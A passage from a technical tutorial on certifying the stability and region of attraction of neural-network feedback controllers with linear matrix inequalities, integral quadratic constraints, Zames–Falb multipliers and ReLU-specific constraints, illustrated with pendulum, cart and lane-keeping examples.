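The first converges for |x| < 3.997 and the second for |y| < 5.0, so the region of attraction is a rectangle. With a common δ, the test fails as soon as δ reaches 3.997, and the best certified ellipse is a circle of about that radius, which covers 63% of the rectangle. With separate bounds, the ellipse can extend almost to 5.0 in the y direction and cover nearly 79%. The remaining 21% is in the corners, which no ellipse inside the rectangle can reach. But searching for separate bounds by trying ten values for each of 32 first-layer neurons would mean testing 10³² combinations.

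Many ellipsoids are usually feasible for given bounds, so the program needs an objective to choose among them. Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of P, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue p corresponds to a semi-axis of length 1/√p, so smaller eigenvalues mean longer axes. The trace is also the sum of P's diagonal entries, so it is linear in P, as a semidefinite program requires. Minimizing the determinant of P would maximize the volume directly, but this problem is not convex in P.

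The two objectives can lead to different ellipsoids. If P has eigenvalues 1 and 1, its trace is 2 and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. Eigenvalues of 0.01 and 4 have a trace of 4.01, but the ellipse has semi-axes 10 and 0.5 and five times the area. Minimizing the trace favors the circle because short axes increase the trace sharply. The circle may be the better choice for a controller that has to tolerate disturbances from all directions. The trace also depends on the units of the states, so measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians can change which ellipsoid the solver returns.

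### When the test fails

If the LMIs have no solution, the loop may still be stable, and the first thing to try is smaller bounds. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, the sector of each neuron shrinks to a single slope, the derivative at the equilibrium, as the bounds go to zero. When the equilibrium pre-activation is not zero, this requires the tightened upper slope, because the simple choice β = 1 does not shrink. The box of gains then shrinks to one point, and the main LMI reduces to the Lyapunov condition for the linearized loop. The test therefore succeeds for small enough bounds if all the eigenvalues of the linearized loop are inside the unit circle, and always fails if any eigenvalue is outside.

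For smooth networks, then, the theorem tells us no more than linearization about whether the equilibrium is stable, but it also gives a region of attraction of definite size. The one borderline case is when an eigenvalue lies exactly on the unit circle. For example, the loop x(k+1) = tanh(x(k)) converges to zero from every starting point, but its slope at zero is 1, so the strict inequality has no solution.

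When the test fails at a particular size, the failure may reflect a real property of the loop or only the looseness of the inequalities. In the one-neuron example with the sector [0, 1], take x = 1 and w = 0.25. The change in V is (1.2 − 0.2)² − 1 = 0, and the sector product is 0.25 × 0.75, which is positive. No multiplier can make their sum negative, so the LMI has no solution. With a gain of 0.25, every state is an equilibrium, and tanh has this gain at x = 3.997, where the real loop does have an equilibrium. For the pair of ReLUs, the test fails because the inequalities allow both gains to be zero at once, which never happens in the real units at a nonzero state.

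Gyotoku and colleagues look for such counterexamples systematically. They study activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, with every neuron applying the same function, and use a somewhat stronger test than the sector inequalities. If their LMI has no solution, a second LMI, called the dual, must have one. When the dual solution is a rank-one matrix and satisfies a sign condition, they can use it to find a nonzero state and construct a piecewise linear activation function that keeps the loop at that state forever. No valid test could then certify the loop for every function in the class, though the loop may still be stable with tanh.

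For ReLUs, the analysis can settle whether the loop is stable. Nishinaka and colleagues use the fact that w is the ReLU of v if and only if w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. Because these conditions describe the ReLU exactly, a rank-one solution of their dual LMI gives a starting state from which the real loop's trajectory does not converge to zero. In one example with two states and five ReLUs, that state is (−0.63, −0.78), and the trajectory moves directly away from the origin, with its distance growing by about 11% per unit of time. In another example of the same size, their LMI proved the loop stable, while a less precise, established test for slope-restricted functions had no solution.

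A dual solution of higher rank does not settle the question. Both methods also assume the linear part is stable without the activations. To apply them to an unstable plant, an engineer would first have to move some of the control into the linear part, for example by splitting each activation into a linear term with the midpoint slope and a remainder.

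## How are errors in the plant model included?

The stability theorem assumes that A and B describe the plant exactly. No model is that accurate, and many plants, including the pendulum, are not linear. Yin and colleagues handle both problems by treating the plant like the network. They keep the known linear part in the matrices and put everything else into a block.

### Two blocks around one linear system

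They write the uncertain plant as

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B_q q(k) + B_u u(k)

p(k) = C x(k) + D_q q(k) + D_u u(k)

q = Δ(p)

The perturbation Δ maps the signal p to q. These equations make the plant an LFT with Δ as its block. The network is also an LFT, so substituting its expression for u gives one linear system connected to two blocks, φ and Δ. We know φ exactly, but usually know only that Δ belongs to some set.

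With a second block, the triangular form of N_vw no longer guarantees a well-posed loop, because p can depend on q at the same instant. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two blocks and assumes that the loop is well-posed for every admissible Δ.

For an example, take the loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)) again, but let the actuator deliver anything within 10% of the command. Then p = u, the plant receives u + q, and

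x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 w(k) + q(k), with 0.01 p(k)² − q(k)² ≥ 0

The inequality for q is quadratic, like a sector bound, so it can enter the main LMI with its own multiplier. With P = 1 and the sector [0.3, 1], multipliers of 1.65 for the neuron and 41 for the perturbation make the matrix negative definite. The interval |x| ≤ 3.32 from the earlier example therefore remains certified with the inaccurate actuator.

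The upper limit on what the test can certify shrinks from 3.997 to 3.59. This drop reflects a real limit of the system rather than conservatism in the test, because a loop whose actuator always delivers 90% of the command has an equilibrium at 3.59. If the error can reach 75%, the actuator may deliver only a quarter of the command, which is just enough to cancel the plant's growth near zero, so no interval passes the test.

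### Integral quadratic constraints

A perturbation with memory needs a bound summed over time instead of one at each step. For example, if each command reaches the plant one step late, the error is q(k) = p(k−1) − p(k). This can be large even when p(k) is zero, so no multiple of p(k) bounds it. But if the signals start from zero, the sum of q² up to any step is at most four times the sum of p² up to the same step.

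This is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). The general form first passes p and q through a stable linear filter with state ψ and output z:

ψ(k+1) = A_ψ ψ(k) + B_ψp p(k) + B_ψq q(k), with ψ(0) = 0

z(k) = C_ψ ψ(k) + D_ψp p(k) + D_ψq q(k)

The perturbation satisfies the IQC defined by this filter and a symmetric matrix Q if

z(0)ᵀQ z(0) + z(1)ᵀQ z(1) + … + z(N)ᵀQ z(N) ≥ 0 for every N ≥ 0

The filter exists only in the proof, where it describes Δ more precisely than p and q alone can. For the late command, a filter that stores the previous value of p can output z = (p(k) − p(k−1), q(k)). The two entries have the same size at every step, so z₁² − z₂² = 0. If the command changes by 1% per step, this constraint limits the error to about 1% of the command. The constraint without a filter would allow an error twice as large as the command.

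Yin and colleagues note that IQCs can describe perturbations such as saturation, time delays, unmodelled dynamics and slope-restricted nonlinearities. For Ma and colleagues, the uncertainties that degrade control loops with neural controllers also include adversarial attacks and faults.

### Hard and soft constraints

The definition above is of a hard IQC, which must hold for the sum up to every finite step. A soft IQC need only hold for the infinite sum. For example, a pure one-step delay, q(k) = p(k−1), eventually outputs everything that enters it, so the infinite sum of q² − p² is zero for any signal of finite energy. The sum up to step N is −p(N)², because the last input has not yet come out. The delay therefore satisfies this constraint as a soft IQC but not as a hard one. Reversing the signs to p² − q² gives a hard IQC.

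The Lyapunov proof sums inequalities up to a finite step, so it needs hard constraints. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) gives this reason for distinguishing hard from soft constraints. The distinction matters in practice because IQC libraries usually state constraints in the frequency domain, as *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) points out, and in the time domain such a constraint is guaranteed to hold only for the infinite sum.

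Every way of converting a frequency-domain constraint into a filter and a matrix Q gives a soft IQC, but only some give a hard one, according to *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017). A hard version always exists for a positive-negative constraint, in which the terms in p alone are positive and those in q alone are negative, as in 0.01p² − q². *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) shows that soft and hard coincide if such a constraint is also constant over frequency.

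Where no hard version exists, *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) uses a finite sum with a terminal cost, a quadratic term in the filter's final state that makes up any shortfall. In the delay example, a filter that stores the previous input holds p(N) after step N, and adding its square brings the sum back to zero.

### The robust stability theorem

The second theorem of Yin and colleagues uses hard IQCs. It stacks the states of the plant and the filter into an enlarged state ζ = (x, ψ), with the Lyapunov function V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ. As in the first theorem, the analyst chooses bounds dᵢ for the first layer and computes local sectors from them. The main LMI becomes

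V(ζ(k+1)) − V(ζ(k)) + Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ + z(k)ᵀQ z(k) < 0

for every nonzero combination of ζ, w and q, where sᵢ is again the sector product of neuron i. The containment LMIs are the same as before, except that zeros pad each row of W₁ to the length of ζ. If P, the λᵢ and Q satisfy these conditions, the equilibrium is stable for every Δ that satisfies the IQC. Let P_x be the upper left block of P, which belongs to x. Every starting state with xᵀP_x x ≤ 1 then converges to zero, whichever of these perturbations is the real one.

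The proof differs from the first one in an important way. The IQC term can be negative at a single step, so V can rise for a while. Only the sum of the IQC terms is sure to be non-negative. Adding up the main LMI from step 0 to step N gives

V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε (|ζ(0)|² + … + |ζ(N)|²)

for some ε > 0. V therefore never exceeds its starting value, which keeps ζ in the ellipsoid where the sectors are valid, and ζ must tend to zero because the sum on the right cannot grow without limit.

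Since the filter starts at zero, the certified region is the slice of the larger ellipsoid at ψ = 0. Every state in this slice is a safe starting state, but a trajectory that starts there can leave the slice temporarily. Once ψ is nonzero, the proof guarantees only that x stays in the projection of the full ellipsoid onto the plant's states, which may be larger than the slice.

A class of perturbations usually satisfies many IQCs with the same filter but different matrices Q. If LMIs describe the permitted Q, the solver can choose Q along with P and the λᵢ. It minimizes the trace of P_x to make the region large. *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by training the constraint jointly with a network that helps to estimate a plant's state.

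The same framework can also use filters to describe the activations, for example with the off-by-one IQC, which relates a neuron's behaviour at successive time steps.

The theorem also requires assumptions that the first one did not. The equilibrium must be at zero and Δ must return zero for a zero input, so that no admissible perturbation moves the equilibrium. If Δ has an internal state, that state must start at zero, so the theorem does not cover, for example, an actuator that is still vibrating when the controller takes over.

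### The pendulum experiment

Yin and colleagues tested the theorem on a pendulum that the controller has to hold upright:

ml² θ̈ = mgl sin θ − μθ̇ + sat(u)

The mass m is 0.15 kg, the length l is 0.5 m and the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 Nms/rad. The function sat limits the motor torque to 0.7 Nm. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.74 Nm, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum still at angles between about 72° and 108° from upright.

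They trained the controller by policy gradient on these equations, discretized with a time step of 0.02 seconds. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and no biases, which puts the equilibrium at zero. During training, the controller drew each torque from a normal distribution whose mean was the network's output. After training, they used the mean as the torque, so the controller was deterministic.

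The plant contains no unknown parameter. Δ is there for the sine, which they split exactly into a linear term and a remainder:

sin θ = θ − q, with q = Δ(θ) = θ − sin θ

For angles within 0.73 rad, or 42°, of upright, the ratio of q to θ is between 0 and 0.087, and the slope of q is between 0 and 1 − cos(0.73) = 0.2548. The analysis replaces each nonlinearity with bounds:

| Nonlinearity | Assumed range | Bounds |
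|---|---|---|
| θ − sin θ | \|θ\| ≤ 0.73 rad | sector [0, 0.087] and slope [0, 0.2548] |
| Torque limit | commands up to ū | sector [0.7/ū, 1] |
| 64 tanh units | first-layer pre-activations within 0.1 of zero | local sectors |

Here ū is the largest command the network can output when the first layer stays within its range. The analysis uses a sector IQC and an off-by-one IQC for the sine term, but only sector constraints for the tanh units.

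The semidefinite program had a solution. Yin and colleagues plot the certified ellipse in the plane of angle and speed but do not state its area. The ellipse lies within the limits on the angle and on the first-layer pre-activations, as it must for the bounds to be valid.

The same method can handle other nonlinear plants. The engineer subtracts a linear part, bounds the remainder over some range of states, and requires the ellipsoid to stay within that range. A wider range needs looser bounds. The sector of the sine term is [0, 0.335] for |θ| ≤ 1.5 rad and [0, 1] for |θ| ≤ π. The second sector is wide enough to include a plant with no gravity.

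The certificate also covers any other gravity term that lies between 0.913θ and θ and stays within the slope limits, because it satisfies the same inequalities. Gravity could therefore be up to 8.7% weaker than in the linear model. But if gravity were 1% stronger, the pendulum would violate the sector near the upright position, and the certificate would not apply. Δ also does not include errors in the friction or the difference between the discretized equations and a pendulum that moves continuously. Yin and colleagues did include an unknown actuator error in their second experiment, on a car's steering.

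Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) found in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* that covering known functions with inequalities can greatly reduce the certified area. Their pendulum has the same mass and length, a friction coefficient of 0.1 and an unknown input error of up to 25%. The controller is a recurrent network with eight ReLU units. When they described the sine, the torque limit and the network with quadratic constraints, an LMI test certified an area of 0.80 rad·rad/s. They then kept the quadratic constraint only for the unknown input error and analyzed the known functions directly with a branch-and-bound program, which divides the states into ever smaller boxes. For the same controller and the same quadratic function V, the certified area rose to 6.0 rad·rad/s. The LMI test took about two seconds and the branch-and-bound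 program took 21 minutes.

So most of the region that the LMI test missed was lost by using quadratic constraints for functions that the engineers knew exactly. These constraints are much harder to avoid for the unknown part of the plant, which has no formula to analyze.

### Interval matrices

Sometimes an engineer knows only a range for each entry of a linear plant's A and B matrices. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) proves stability for every plant in such a range. It uses a Schur complement to make the main LMI affine in A and B. Every plant in the range is a weighted average of extreme plants, in which each entry is at an endpoint of its interval. Therefore, if the same P and multipliers satisfy the LMI for every extreme plant, they satisfy it for every plant in the range.

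With n states and m inputs there are up to 2^(n(n+m)) extreme plants. That is at most 64 for the pendulum, but 17 million for a plant with four states and two inputs. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three relaxed conditions that avoid the enumeration. All three rely on a matrix version of the inequality 2ab ≤ γa² + b²/γ, which bounds the effect of an uncertain entry for any positive weight γ, and leave the solver to choose the weights:

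- **Condition I** gives each uncertain entry its own weight.
- **Condition II** replaces these weights with two diagonal matrices.
- **Condition III** adds a full matrix that separates the nominal plant from the uncertainty.

Zhang and Xu prove that if one condition has a solution, so do the other two, and the certified regions are the same. But for the pendulum network, conditions I, II and III have 203, 137 and 2,549 unknowns, so condition II is usually the one to use.

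In their main comparison, the plant is a row of carts joined by springs and dampers, with 5% uncertainty in every stiffness and damping coefficient. The controllers are tanh networks with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units:

| Carts | Time, condition II | Time, all extreme plants | Volume, condition II | Volume, all extreme plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.14 s | 2.2 s | 288.2 | 288.9 |
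| 3 | 0.17 s | 673 s | 2,036 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 0.32 s | over 3 hours | 22,473 | unfinished |

For three carts, the relaxed condition loses less than 1% of the volume and is about 4,000 times as fast.

Zhang and Xu also analyzed the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues, letting the pendulum's length vary between 0.49 and 0.51 m. They certified a region with an area of 1.560 using the relaxed conditions and 1.561 using the extreme plants. We cannot compare these areas with that of the ellipse of Yin and colleagues, because Zhang and Xu use a tenth of the friction and replace sin θ with θ. Their certificate covers errors in the length but not the full nonlinearity of gravity. For a pendulum of exactly 0.5 m, sin θ leaves the range allowed by the length errors at roughly 0.34 rad.

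Intervals also leave out any connection between the entries. A shorter pendulum has both a larger gravity term g/l and a larger input term 1/(ml²). At 0.49 m these are 20.0 and 27.8, and at 0.51 m they are 19.2 and 25.6. The intervals also allow 20.0 together with 25.6, which no length produces, and the proof has to cover that plant too. An LFT in which the same unknown appears several times would keep the connection.

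The interval-matrix and IQC approaches are related, although Zhang and Xu consider the IQC theorem not directly applicable to interval matrices. If an entry of A is uncertain by at most a, its error contributes a signal q = f xⱼ with |f| ≤ a, which satisfies a²xⱼ² − q² ≥ 0. This inequality is a hard IQC without a filter, and the weights γ serve as its multipliers.

### Plants that multiply the state by the input

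In a bilinear plant, the effect of the input depends on the state. One example is

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + 0.5 x(k) u(k)

As long as |x| ≤ 1.25, the last term is at most 62.5% of u(k) in magnitude, so we can treat it as an actuator error of that size. With u = −0.8 tanh(x), the test certifies the interval |x| ≤ 1.25. The negative limit is almost exact, since the real loop has an equilibrium at −1.26. For positive x, the loop converges from every starting state because the last term always reinforces the control input. The test can't prove this convergence because the inequality limits the size of the term but not its sign.

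*Control of bilinear systems using gain-scheduling* (2023) also starts from a linear fractional representation of bilinear plants. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés extend the approach to plant models that contain neural networks, which arise when engineers learn a plant's response to its input from data. They design the controller by solving LMIs, and the controller must then solve an implicit equation for the input u at each step.

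One approach is to rewrite the whole model exactly as an LFT with two kinds of block. One kind contains the activation functions, described by their slope limits. The other contains the products of the state with the input or the hidden units, and treats the state as an unknown but bounded gain. That bound holds only in a chosen region around the equilibrium, so a further LMI keeps the certified ellipsoid inside that region.

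Their example has four states and two inputs, and ReLU networks replace the functions e^u − 1 and u³/(1 + u²). The chosen region is a ball of radius 0.08, and they report a trace of 0.1959 for the matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared semi-axes of the certified ellipsoid. These figures are inconsistent, because an ellipsoid inside that ball can have a trace of at most 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256. They would be consistent if 0.08 were the limit on the squared distance. The theorem applies to the plant model with the networks in it, so the proof does not cover any difference between a network and the function it replaces.

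### When the real plant lies outside the set

Measurements or physics must establish that the real plant belongs to the assumed set, because no LMI can check this. Suppose an engineer certifies |x| ≤ 3.5 for the one-neuron loop with a 10% actuator error, but the real actuator delivers 15% less than the command. The loop then has an equilibrium at 3.39, and a trajectory from 3.5 moves away from zero. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover this plant. A plant outside the set has no guarantee, though its loop may still be stable. For example, an actuator that delivers 30% more than the command would widen the region of attraction to |x| < 5.2.

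A constant disturbance, such as a steady wind, violates the assumption that Δ returns zero for a zero input. Adding 0.1 to the right-hand side of the one-neuron loop's equation moves its equilibrium from 0 to 0.17, so the state no longer converges to zero.

Wang and colleagues compare pairs of trajectories, so they don't need to fix an equilibrium in advance. Their IQCs apply to the difference between two runs with the same Δ, and if their LMI is feasible, this difference is guaranteed to shrink to zero. The analysis therefore allows biases that move the equilibrium. However, it uses the global slope limits 0 and 1, so the plant has to be stable without the network, as it does with the global sector [0, 1].

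Even then, the state may never settle. Wang and colleagues give the counterexample x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + b + q(k), where b is a constant network output and q(k) is alternately 0.1 and 0.2 times x(k). The LMI has a solution and any two trajectories approach each other, but with b = 1 they end up alternating between 2.76 and 2.93. Wang and colleagues prove that all trajectories converge to one point under an additional assumption that ensures at least one converges.

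## How much does the analysis lose, and which tighter descriptions of the activations help?

The stability tests can miss part of the true region of attraction for three reasons. Interval bounds on the pre-activations may be too wide, which loosens every sector computed from them. The activation inequalities also admit outputs that the network never produces. Finally, a quadratic Lyapunov function can certify only an ellipsoid, even when the true region has a different shape.

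The loss varies greatly, even between controllers that compute the same function. For the plant that grows by 20% per step, the sector test certified 3.98 out of a possible 3.997 with u = −0.8 tanh(x). It certified at most 0.74 when the same controller was written as −4 tanh(x) + 3.2 tanh(x), and nothing with the pair of ReLUs that implements u = −x. The inequalities cause the whole loss in these examples, because the intervals are exact and V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function.

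Sector bounds do not use the fact that a neuron applies the same function at every step, or that neighbouring neurons usually apply it too. Tighter descriptions add inequalities that express these facts.

### Linking one time step to the next

Suppose a neuron in the sector [0, 1] receives the input 1 at every step. An actual activation function gives the same output every time, but the sector inequality also allows the output to alternate between 1 and 0. Switching the gain like this can destabilize a loop that is stable for every fixed gain.

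The off-by-one IQC, which Yin and colleagues add to their sector bounds, excludes this behaviour. Take an activation function with φ(0) = 0 and a slope between 0 and 1. Write w(k) for its output and q(k) = v(k) − w(k) for the part of the input that it does not pass on. The constraint is

w(0)[q(0) − q(−1)] + w(1)[q(1) − q(0)] + … + w(N)[q(N) − q(N−1)] ≥ 0 for every N ≥ 0

with q(−1) = 0. If the input stays at 1 and the outputs are 1, 0, 1, then q is 0, 1, 0 and the sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which violates the constraint.

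To derive it, note that both w and q never decrease as v increases, because the slope of φ is at least 0 and at most 1. Define

E(v) = ∫₀ᵛ φ(t) dq(t)

which adds up the activation's output over the changes in q as the input moves from 0 to v. E is never negative, since φ(t) has the same sign as t. If the input rises from v(k−1) to v(k), φ is at most w(k) along the way, so E increases by at most w(k)[q(k) − q(k−1)]. If the input falls, φ is at least w(k) along the way while q decreases, and the same bound holds. Adding these bounds from step 0 to step N shows that the sum in the constraint is at least E(v(N)), which is non-negative. The constraint therefore holds for every finite sum, as the Lyapunov proof requires.

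For slopes between m and L, the same argument works with w replaced by w − mv and q by Lv − w. Yin and colleagues compute m from the interval bounds. For tanh on [−0.6, 0.6], m is 0.71, the slope at either end.

The off-by-one constraint cannot exclude a fixed gain, because the straight line w = gv has a constant slope. The analysis can therefore still succeed only if every linear loop with fixed gains in the permitted range is stable. However, it no longer needs a single quadratic function of the plant's state that works for all of these loops, because the Lyapunov function can also depend on q from the previous step, which the filter that defines the constraint stores.

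### Zames–Falb multipliers

The off-by-one IQC is the simplest useful member of a larger family, the Zames–Falb multipliers. They follow from the rearrangement inequality, by which the sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order. Both w and q increase with v, so pairing each w with the q from the same time step gives the largest sum.

For example, if tanh receives the inputs 2 and 0.5, its outputs are 0.964 and 0.462, and the values of q are 1.036 and 0.038. Multiplying values from the same step and adding gives 1.02, but pairing each output with the other step's q gives only 0.52. Shifting one of the lists by any number of steps, forwards or backwards, can never increase the sum. Non-negative combinations of these facts give

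Σₖ w(k) Σᵢ mᵢ q(k − i) ≥ 0

where mᵢ ≤ 0 for every i other than 0, and all the mᵢ add up to at least 0. Signals outside the finite sum count as zero. The off-by-one constraint has m₀ = 1 and m₁ = −1.

Terms that pair an output with an earlier q (positive i) are called causal, and those that pair it with a later q (negative i) are called acausal. Acausal terms do not require the controller to know the future, because the constraint is used only in the proof, and a filter can compute them once both values are available. If the activation function is odd, as tanh is, the mᵢ other than m₀ may have either sign, as long as their absolute values sum to at most m₀.

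*Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021) derives the continuous-time version from the convexity of the activation's integral. Turner credits the original idea to O'Shea, although Zames and Falb worked out the mathematics more precisely. In continuous time, the search covers the dynamics of the multiplier, and the resulting matrix inequalities contain products of unknowns. In discrete time, a finite list of numbers mᵢ can define a multiplier, and these numbers enter the LMI linearly. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (2018) shows that a long enough finite list can replace any infinite list.

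For a single monotone activation, *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) describes this as the most general class of time-invariant multipliers known. Turner thinks the existence of such a multiplier is probably close to necessary for stability with every function in the class. A benchmark that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use gives a sense of the remaining gap. It connects one activation in negative feedback to the linear system

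G(z) = α (2z + 0.92) / (z² − 0.5z)

and asks how large α can be. With the linear activation w = v, the loop becomes unstable at α = 1.087, so no valid test for all functions with slopes between 0 and 1 can go beyond that. The sector test certifies α up to 0.65, and Zames–Falb multipliers certify α up to 0.91.

Networks have many activations, which makes the search harder. One of the continuous-time methods had already been extended to several nonlinearities, but Turner considers that extension too conservative and too computationally demanding.

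### The steering experiment

Yin and colleagues tested the off-by-one constraint on a car that must keep to its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The state contains the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and steers the front wheels by up to 30° either way.

They trained it by policy gradient on a discretized model with a time step of 0.02 seconds. At each step, they drew the road's curvature at random, with bends as tight as 200 m in radius. The analysis, however, assumes a straight road, which puts the equilibrium at zero. It also adds an unknown linear actuator error, which can have its own dynamics but has a gain of at most 0.1 at any frequency.

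They ran the same semidefinite program with and without the off-by-one constraint:

| | Sector bounds only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P_x | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(P_x⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible first-layer bound | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The determinant grew by a factor of 3.4. The volume of the certified ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it grew by a factor of about 1.85. Yin and colleagues incorrectly describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself. With four states, the increase in volume is an average increase of 17% along each axis.

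Both ellipsoids use a first-layer bound of 0.6, so the comparison does not use the larger bound that the new constraint allows. The lower sector slope of a first-layer tanh unit is 0.87 at a bound of 0.67 and 0.63 at a bound of 1.4. The off-by-one constraint therefore lets the proof succeed with much looser sectors, as one would expect if the sector test had been failing because of gains that change over time. Yin and colleagues do not know the true region of attraction for this car, so the experiment measures the improvement but not the remaining loss.

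The constraint needs one extra filter state per neuron to store the previous value. The car has four states, so P has 10 independent entries. Adding 64 filter states raises this to 2,346, not counting any filter for the actuator error.

### Longer filters and full-block multipliers

In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (2021), Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues extend the local test of Yin and colleagues from the off-by-one constraint to Zames–Falb multipliers of any finite length, including acausal ones. They prove that the acausal constraints hold for every finite sum, so they can be used directly in the Lyapunov proof. To include ℓ earlier steps and ℓ later ones, their filter stores the last ℓ inputs and outputs of each neuron. Even with ℓ = 1, the steering network would need 128 filter states, and P would have 8,778 independent entries.

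They also improve on the way the test combines sector inequalities. Instead of one weight per neuron, they allow a full-block multiplier, which is any symmetric matrix Π that satisfies

[I ; D]ᵀ Π [I ; D] ≥ 0

for every diagonal matrix D of gains within the sectors. If a single P proves stability for all these gains, some full-block multiplier will confirm it, whereas individual weights may not. This removes the loss from adding up separate inequalities. It does not remove the loss from allowing gains that the real network never has.

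The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every D. Even if it is enough to check the corners of the box, where each gain is at one end of its range, 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ corners. Pauli and colleagues also give a larger full-block multiplier that includes the slope limits, using the change in each neuron's input and output since the previous step.

### When one neuron can constrain another

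The rearrangement inequality does not depend on time. It only requires that the same function produced all the pairs of w and q, so the pairs can also come from different neurons at the same step. For two neurons, it becomes

(w₁ − w₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0

With more neurons, the general constraint is wᵀTq ≥ 0, where T is a matrix with off-diagonal entries that are at most zero and non-negative row and column sums. The off-diagonal entries couple the neurons.

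This coupling removes the loss in the example with −4 tanh(x) + 3.2 tanh(x). Both neurons have the input x, so q₁ − q₂ = −(w₁ − w₂), and the constraint becomes −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if the two outputs are equal. With a large enough multiplier on this constraint, the test behaves as though there were only one neuron, and the certified interval grows from 0.74 back to 3.98.

Coupling is valid only if the functions in the block are identical after the shift to the equilibrium. They are identical if the network has no biases, its equilibrium is at zero, and all the neurons use the same activation. If the network has biases or its equilibrium is elsewhere, the shift usually gives each neuron a different function, and Pauli and colleagues then allow only diagonal multipliers.

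The small ReLU network with the corrected output bias violates the coupled constraint because its first two shifted activations are different functions, max(0, ṽ₁₁) and max(−0.5, ṽ₁₂). If both inputs are −0.3, the outputs are 0 and −0.3, and the values of q are −0.3 and 0. The product in the constraint is then 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09, but it must be nonnegative. A stability proof that used the constraint could therefore succeed even though the loop is unstable. Separate sector and off-by-one constraints remain valid for this network, because each neuron's function stays the same over time.

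The original version of LipSDP, the semidefinite program that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, contained a similar mistake. It allowed coupled multipliers for the differences between two runs of the network, an error that Pauli, Koch and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The coupled inequality compares two values of the same function, but the change in a neuron's output depends on where the change in its input starts as well as on its size.

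For example, consider the network

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Between x = 0 and x = 1 its output rises from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A change in x changes both pre-activations by the same amount. The coupled inequality, wrongly applied to these changes, would force both neurons' outputs to change equally, so u would never change and the Lipschitz constant would be zero. The versions of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer do not have this problem.

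Where coupling is valid, it adds many unknowns. The formulas of Pauli and colleagues give these numbers for two layers of 32 neurons, with Zames–Falb filters that reach one step back and one step forward:

| Multiplier | Unknowns | Needs identical activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sector, one weight per neuron | 64 | no |
| Sector, full block | 8,256 | no |
| Sector and slope, full block | 32,896 | no |
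| Zames–Falb, separate neurons | 192 | no |
| Zames–Falb, coupled within each layer | 6,144 | yes |
| Zames–Falb, coupled across the network | 12,288 | yes |

An engineer can start with the class that takes the least computation and move to a larger one if the proof fails. A controller trained without biases gives the engineer more options, but its shape is restricted as described earlier.

### Constraints specific to ReLU

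Every constraint so far also covers functions other than the network's own activation. For ReLU it is possible to be much more specific. Let

c = w − v = max(0, −v)

so that w is the positive part of the input and c is the size of its negative part. Both are non-negative, and at least one of them is zero. For neurons i and j, this gives

wᵢcᵢ = 0, wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, cᵢcⱼ ≥ 0 and wᵢcⱼ ≥ 0

The equality is called complementarity. Because it is an equality, its multiplier can have either sign. The other relations come from multiplying non-negative numbers, and their multipliers must be non-negative. Polynomial methods such as the one in *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) also use the fact that such conditions describe ReLU exactly.

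These products solve the problem with the two ReLUs that implement u = −x. Their inputs are x and −x, so c₁ = w₁ − x and c₂ = w₂ + x. Expanding the brackets shows that

w₁w₂ + c₁c₂ − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ = −(w₁ − w₂ − x)²

The left side is non-negative for a ReLU, so w₁ − w₂ must equal x. The closed loop is then x(k+1) = 0.2x(k), as it should be. The LMI is also feasible, which proves global stability. One solution is P = 1, with a weight of 2 on w₁w₂ and c₁c₂ and a weight of −2.1 on w₁c₁ and w₂c₂.

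This result requires the product c₁c₂. The sector test failed because of the case where both outputs are zero. In that case c₁c₂ would equal −x², which is negative unless x = 0.

*Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn) uses some of these products to improve two classical tests in continuous time. The circle criterion is the global sector test with a quadratic Lyapunov function. The strengthened version replaces the diagonal matrix of multipliers with a full matrix V, whose off-diagonal entries must be at most zero and whose diagonal entries can have either sign. It also adds a matrix of non-negative weights for the products wᵢwⱼ. Every solution of the ordinary circle criterion also solves the new one, so the new test always certifies at least as much.

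Richardson and colleagues also derive the products cᵢcⱼ, but leave them out of the final criteria to keep the matrix inequalities simple. As a result, their criteria require the linear part to be stable on its own, as the global sector test does, so they cannot certify an unstable plant whose only stabilizing feedback passes through ReLUs.

### One ReLU at several time steps

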